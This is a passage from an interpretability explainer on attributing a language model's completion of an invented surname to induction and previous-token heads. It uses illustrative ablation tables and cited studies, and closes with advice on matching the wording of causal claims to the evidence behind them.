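
where $A_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention that the head pays, at the copy of token $k$, to the token that followed the original. On A B C A B C, a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the first B from the second A, and 0.7 on the first C from the second B, scores 0.8. A high score shows only where the head attends, so the analyst still has to intervene.

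The target metric is the logit of "Quill" minus the logit of "said". As Ayonrinde and Jaburi require, this keeps the explanation about the network rather than the sampling method that picks a word from its probabilities. The contrast prompt changes the first "Marta" to "Elena" and supplies the activations for replaced heads.

| Change (all results illustrative) | Lead of "Quill" on this prompt | Average fall in the lead on 200 similar prompts (standard deviation) |
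|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | – |
| First "Marta" becomes "Elena" | −1.8 | 6.8 (1.2) |
| Replace the strongest induction head | 4.4 | 0.7 (0.6) |
| Replace all four induction heads | −0.4 | 5.4 (1.1) |
| Replace both previous-token heads | 0.3 | 4.8 (1.3) |
| Replace four random heads from the same layers | 5.1 | 0.1 (0.3) |

Changing the name lowers the lead by 7.0. Replacing the four induction heads one at a time lowers it by 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.8, but replacing them together lowers it by 5.6. The heads are therefore partly redundant, and an explanation should cite them as a group.

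### For a reader who wants to predict the model

> The model wrote "Quill" because "Quill" followed "Marta" earlier in the prompt. Some attention heads find the earlier copy of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely. The same should happen with other invented names, unless the prompt gives two surnames for one first name.

| Item | Report (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Contrast | "Quill" rather than "said"; "Marta" rather than "Elena" at the start |
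| Intervention | Change the first name at its first mention |
| Effect | 7.0 logits here; 6.8 on average, standard deviation 1.2. The rule predicts the winner on 188 of 200 new prompts (95% interval: 90% to 97%) |
| Tested and rejected | The mere presence of "Quill", which is also in the "Elena" prompt; anything special about this name |
| Left unexplained | 12 of the 200 new prompts |
| Would refute it | The surname wins as often when the first mention has a different first name |

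Nine of the 12 misses involved two people with the same first name. The exception in the explanation is based on those nine, so the analyst should test it on new prompts before relying on it.

This reader doesn't need to know which heads are involved, but what they do suggests where the rule might fail. In a real model, the heads may do something more complicated than the explanation implies. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests on a two-layer model without MLP blocks, using text where copying was likely to help. In one example, the model had to complete "Dursley", which spans three tokens.

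Feeding the two induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the inputs that the heads use under the standard account: the previous token's identity for the keys, and the token itself for the queries and values. This recovered 35% of the difference. Allowing for the usual attention patterns of the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 62%, and letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Their most detailed specific account recovered 89%.

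The gain from extra tokens may occur because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. If so, when the letter began with "Ms Marta Quill", a later "Ms Marta" should bring back "Quill" more reliably than "Marta" alone. The analyst can test this with a few more prompts.

### For a reader who wants to change the model

> Four induction heads together put "Quill" ahead of "said". Replacing all four makes the model write "said" on this prompt, but replacing only one leaves "Quill" ahead. Removing them permanently would also damage other exact copying, such as serial numbers.

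| Item | Report (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Contrast | "Quill" rather than "said" |
| Intervention | Replace the four heads' outputs with those from the "Elena" prompt |
| Effect | 5.6 logits here; 5.4 on average, standard deviation 1.1. "Said" overtakes the surname on 132 of 200 prompts |
| Side effects | With average outputs as the replacement, accuracy at copying random strings falls from 96% to 31% |
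| Tested and rejected | Any one induction head alone (at most 0.8 logits); four random heads (0.1); heads that copy whole words by meaning (0.3) |
| Left unexplained | 1.4 of the 7.0 logits, or 20% |
| Would refute it | On new prompts, replacing random heads lowers the lead as much |

Measuring the side effects requires a different replacement value because a deployed model has no "Elena" prompt to take activations from. The analyst should measure the main effect again with average outputs, which also tests the assumption that the result doesn't depend on the replacement. If "said" then scored higher on only 40 prompts instead of 132, the four heads would be a poor target for a permanent repair.

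Published results suggest that joint removal works, at least in small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Without its induction heads, a model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so more of the behaviour will probably survive in larger models.

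The previous-token heads are another possible target. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of them lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy at copying repeated random text from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after removing matched random heads. In OLMo 1B, removing nine lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero, but removing random heads raised it by 1.2 points, a larger change than the 1-point drop. Only the Pythia result is much use as evidence, and it is limited because the model rarely copied correctly even before any heads were removed.

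Feucht and colleagues show why the side effects need more than one test. When they removed token-level induction heads from Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still copy lists of English words because the heads that copy by meaning could do that too. With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form instead of copying it exactly. A test using only English word lists would have missed both kinds of damage.

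The remaining 1.4 logits may come from heads with low induction scores. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small also raise the logit of the correct next token in repeated random text. The analyst could add such heads to the group and measure how much further the lead falls.

### For a reader who asks where the ability came from

> The model could copy new names this early in training because its data contained a lot of highly repetitive text. Without the most influential of those examples, it would have learned to do so later. It didn't need to see the name "Marta Quill" in training.

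| Item | Report (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Contrast | The four heads exist by step 1,500 rather than later |
| Intervention | Retrain without the 10% of examples from steps 1,000 to 2,000 that most influence the heads |
| Effect | The heads form 400 steps later on average; 310 to 520 across five seeds |
| Tested and rejected | A random 10% of examples (30 steps later; −20 to 90); the name itself, which is not in the corpus |
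| Left unexplained | Why the heads form at all, since every retrained model has them by step 5,000 |
| Would refute it | Removing random examples delays the heads as much |

The contrast has changed from "Quill rather than said" to "early rather than late" because the finished model would have written "Quill" with or without those examples. The retraining by Chen and colleagues supports the same limited claim for real induction heads.

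This explanation should also state how much data the analyst added or removed, because the amount can change which kind of data looks more effective. When Chen and colleagues inserted 12,500 or 25,000 examples into the training of their smallest model, repetitive synthetic text made induction heads form faster than natural text did. With 100,000 examples, natural text worked better. They suggest that the synthetic text did not have enough variety for that many examples. They also checked for side effects in three models and found no clear change in general language modelling or factual recall.

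### Judging someone else's explanation

A judge has to compare the wording of each claim with the experiment behind it. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have made a difference in a particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next level.

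They examined 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of 53.5% could suggest more than the method showed. A language model made the main judgements, with some human checking. When seven models repeated the exercise using fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The definitions aren't settled either, since "encodes" counts as a claim at the highest level in the instructions to the models but at the lowest level in the checklist for authors. The exact percentage therefore means little, but the study gives good reason to check verbs and the word "the".

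| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Wording to use without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Head H causes X" | Replacing H changes X more than replacing random heads does, on stated prompts and with a stated replacement value | "H is active when the model does X" |
| "Document D taught the model X" | Models retrained without D lose X more often than models retrained without a random document, over several seeds | "D contains X and was in the training data" or "D has a high influence score for X" |
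| "The circuit for X is C" | C reproduces X, removing C stops X, and rival circuits fail a test that C passes | "C is one circuit that reproduces X on these prompts" |
| "Repetitive text gave the model head H" | A model trained without such text from start to finish lacks H | "Repetitive text made H form sooner" |

If replacing a head has no effect, the judge should check whether the analyst held later components fixed, because otherwise those components can compensate. Rushing and Nanda found that part of this compensation comes from neurons that normally erase some of the head's output, and that different neurons do this on different prompts.

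The claim about a document is the hardest to support. If the model loses X only when the analyst removes both D and its copies, the result supports the claim "D and its copies taught the model X".

To check a claim about a head's effect on a single prompt, an analyst can run the same network on that prompt again with only the head changed. Joshi and colleagues say that claims about what would have happened in a particular case are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong for this kind of claim. The analyst still has to choose the replacement value and which other components to hold fixed, and the explanation can state both choices.

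The illustrative evidence supports this explanation: "Replacing head 7.3 and three other heads made 'said' overtake the surname on 132 of 200 prompts with invented names. Repetitive training text made these heads form sooner." It does not support a draft that says, "Head 7.3, which the model learned from LaTeX files, is the circuit for completing names." Head 7.3 is the strongest induction head in the example, but replacing it alone lowers the lead by only 0.8. Nobody has ruled out other circuits, and the retraining removed many kinds of repetitive text, not only LaTeX.
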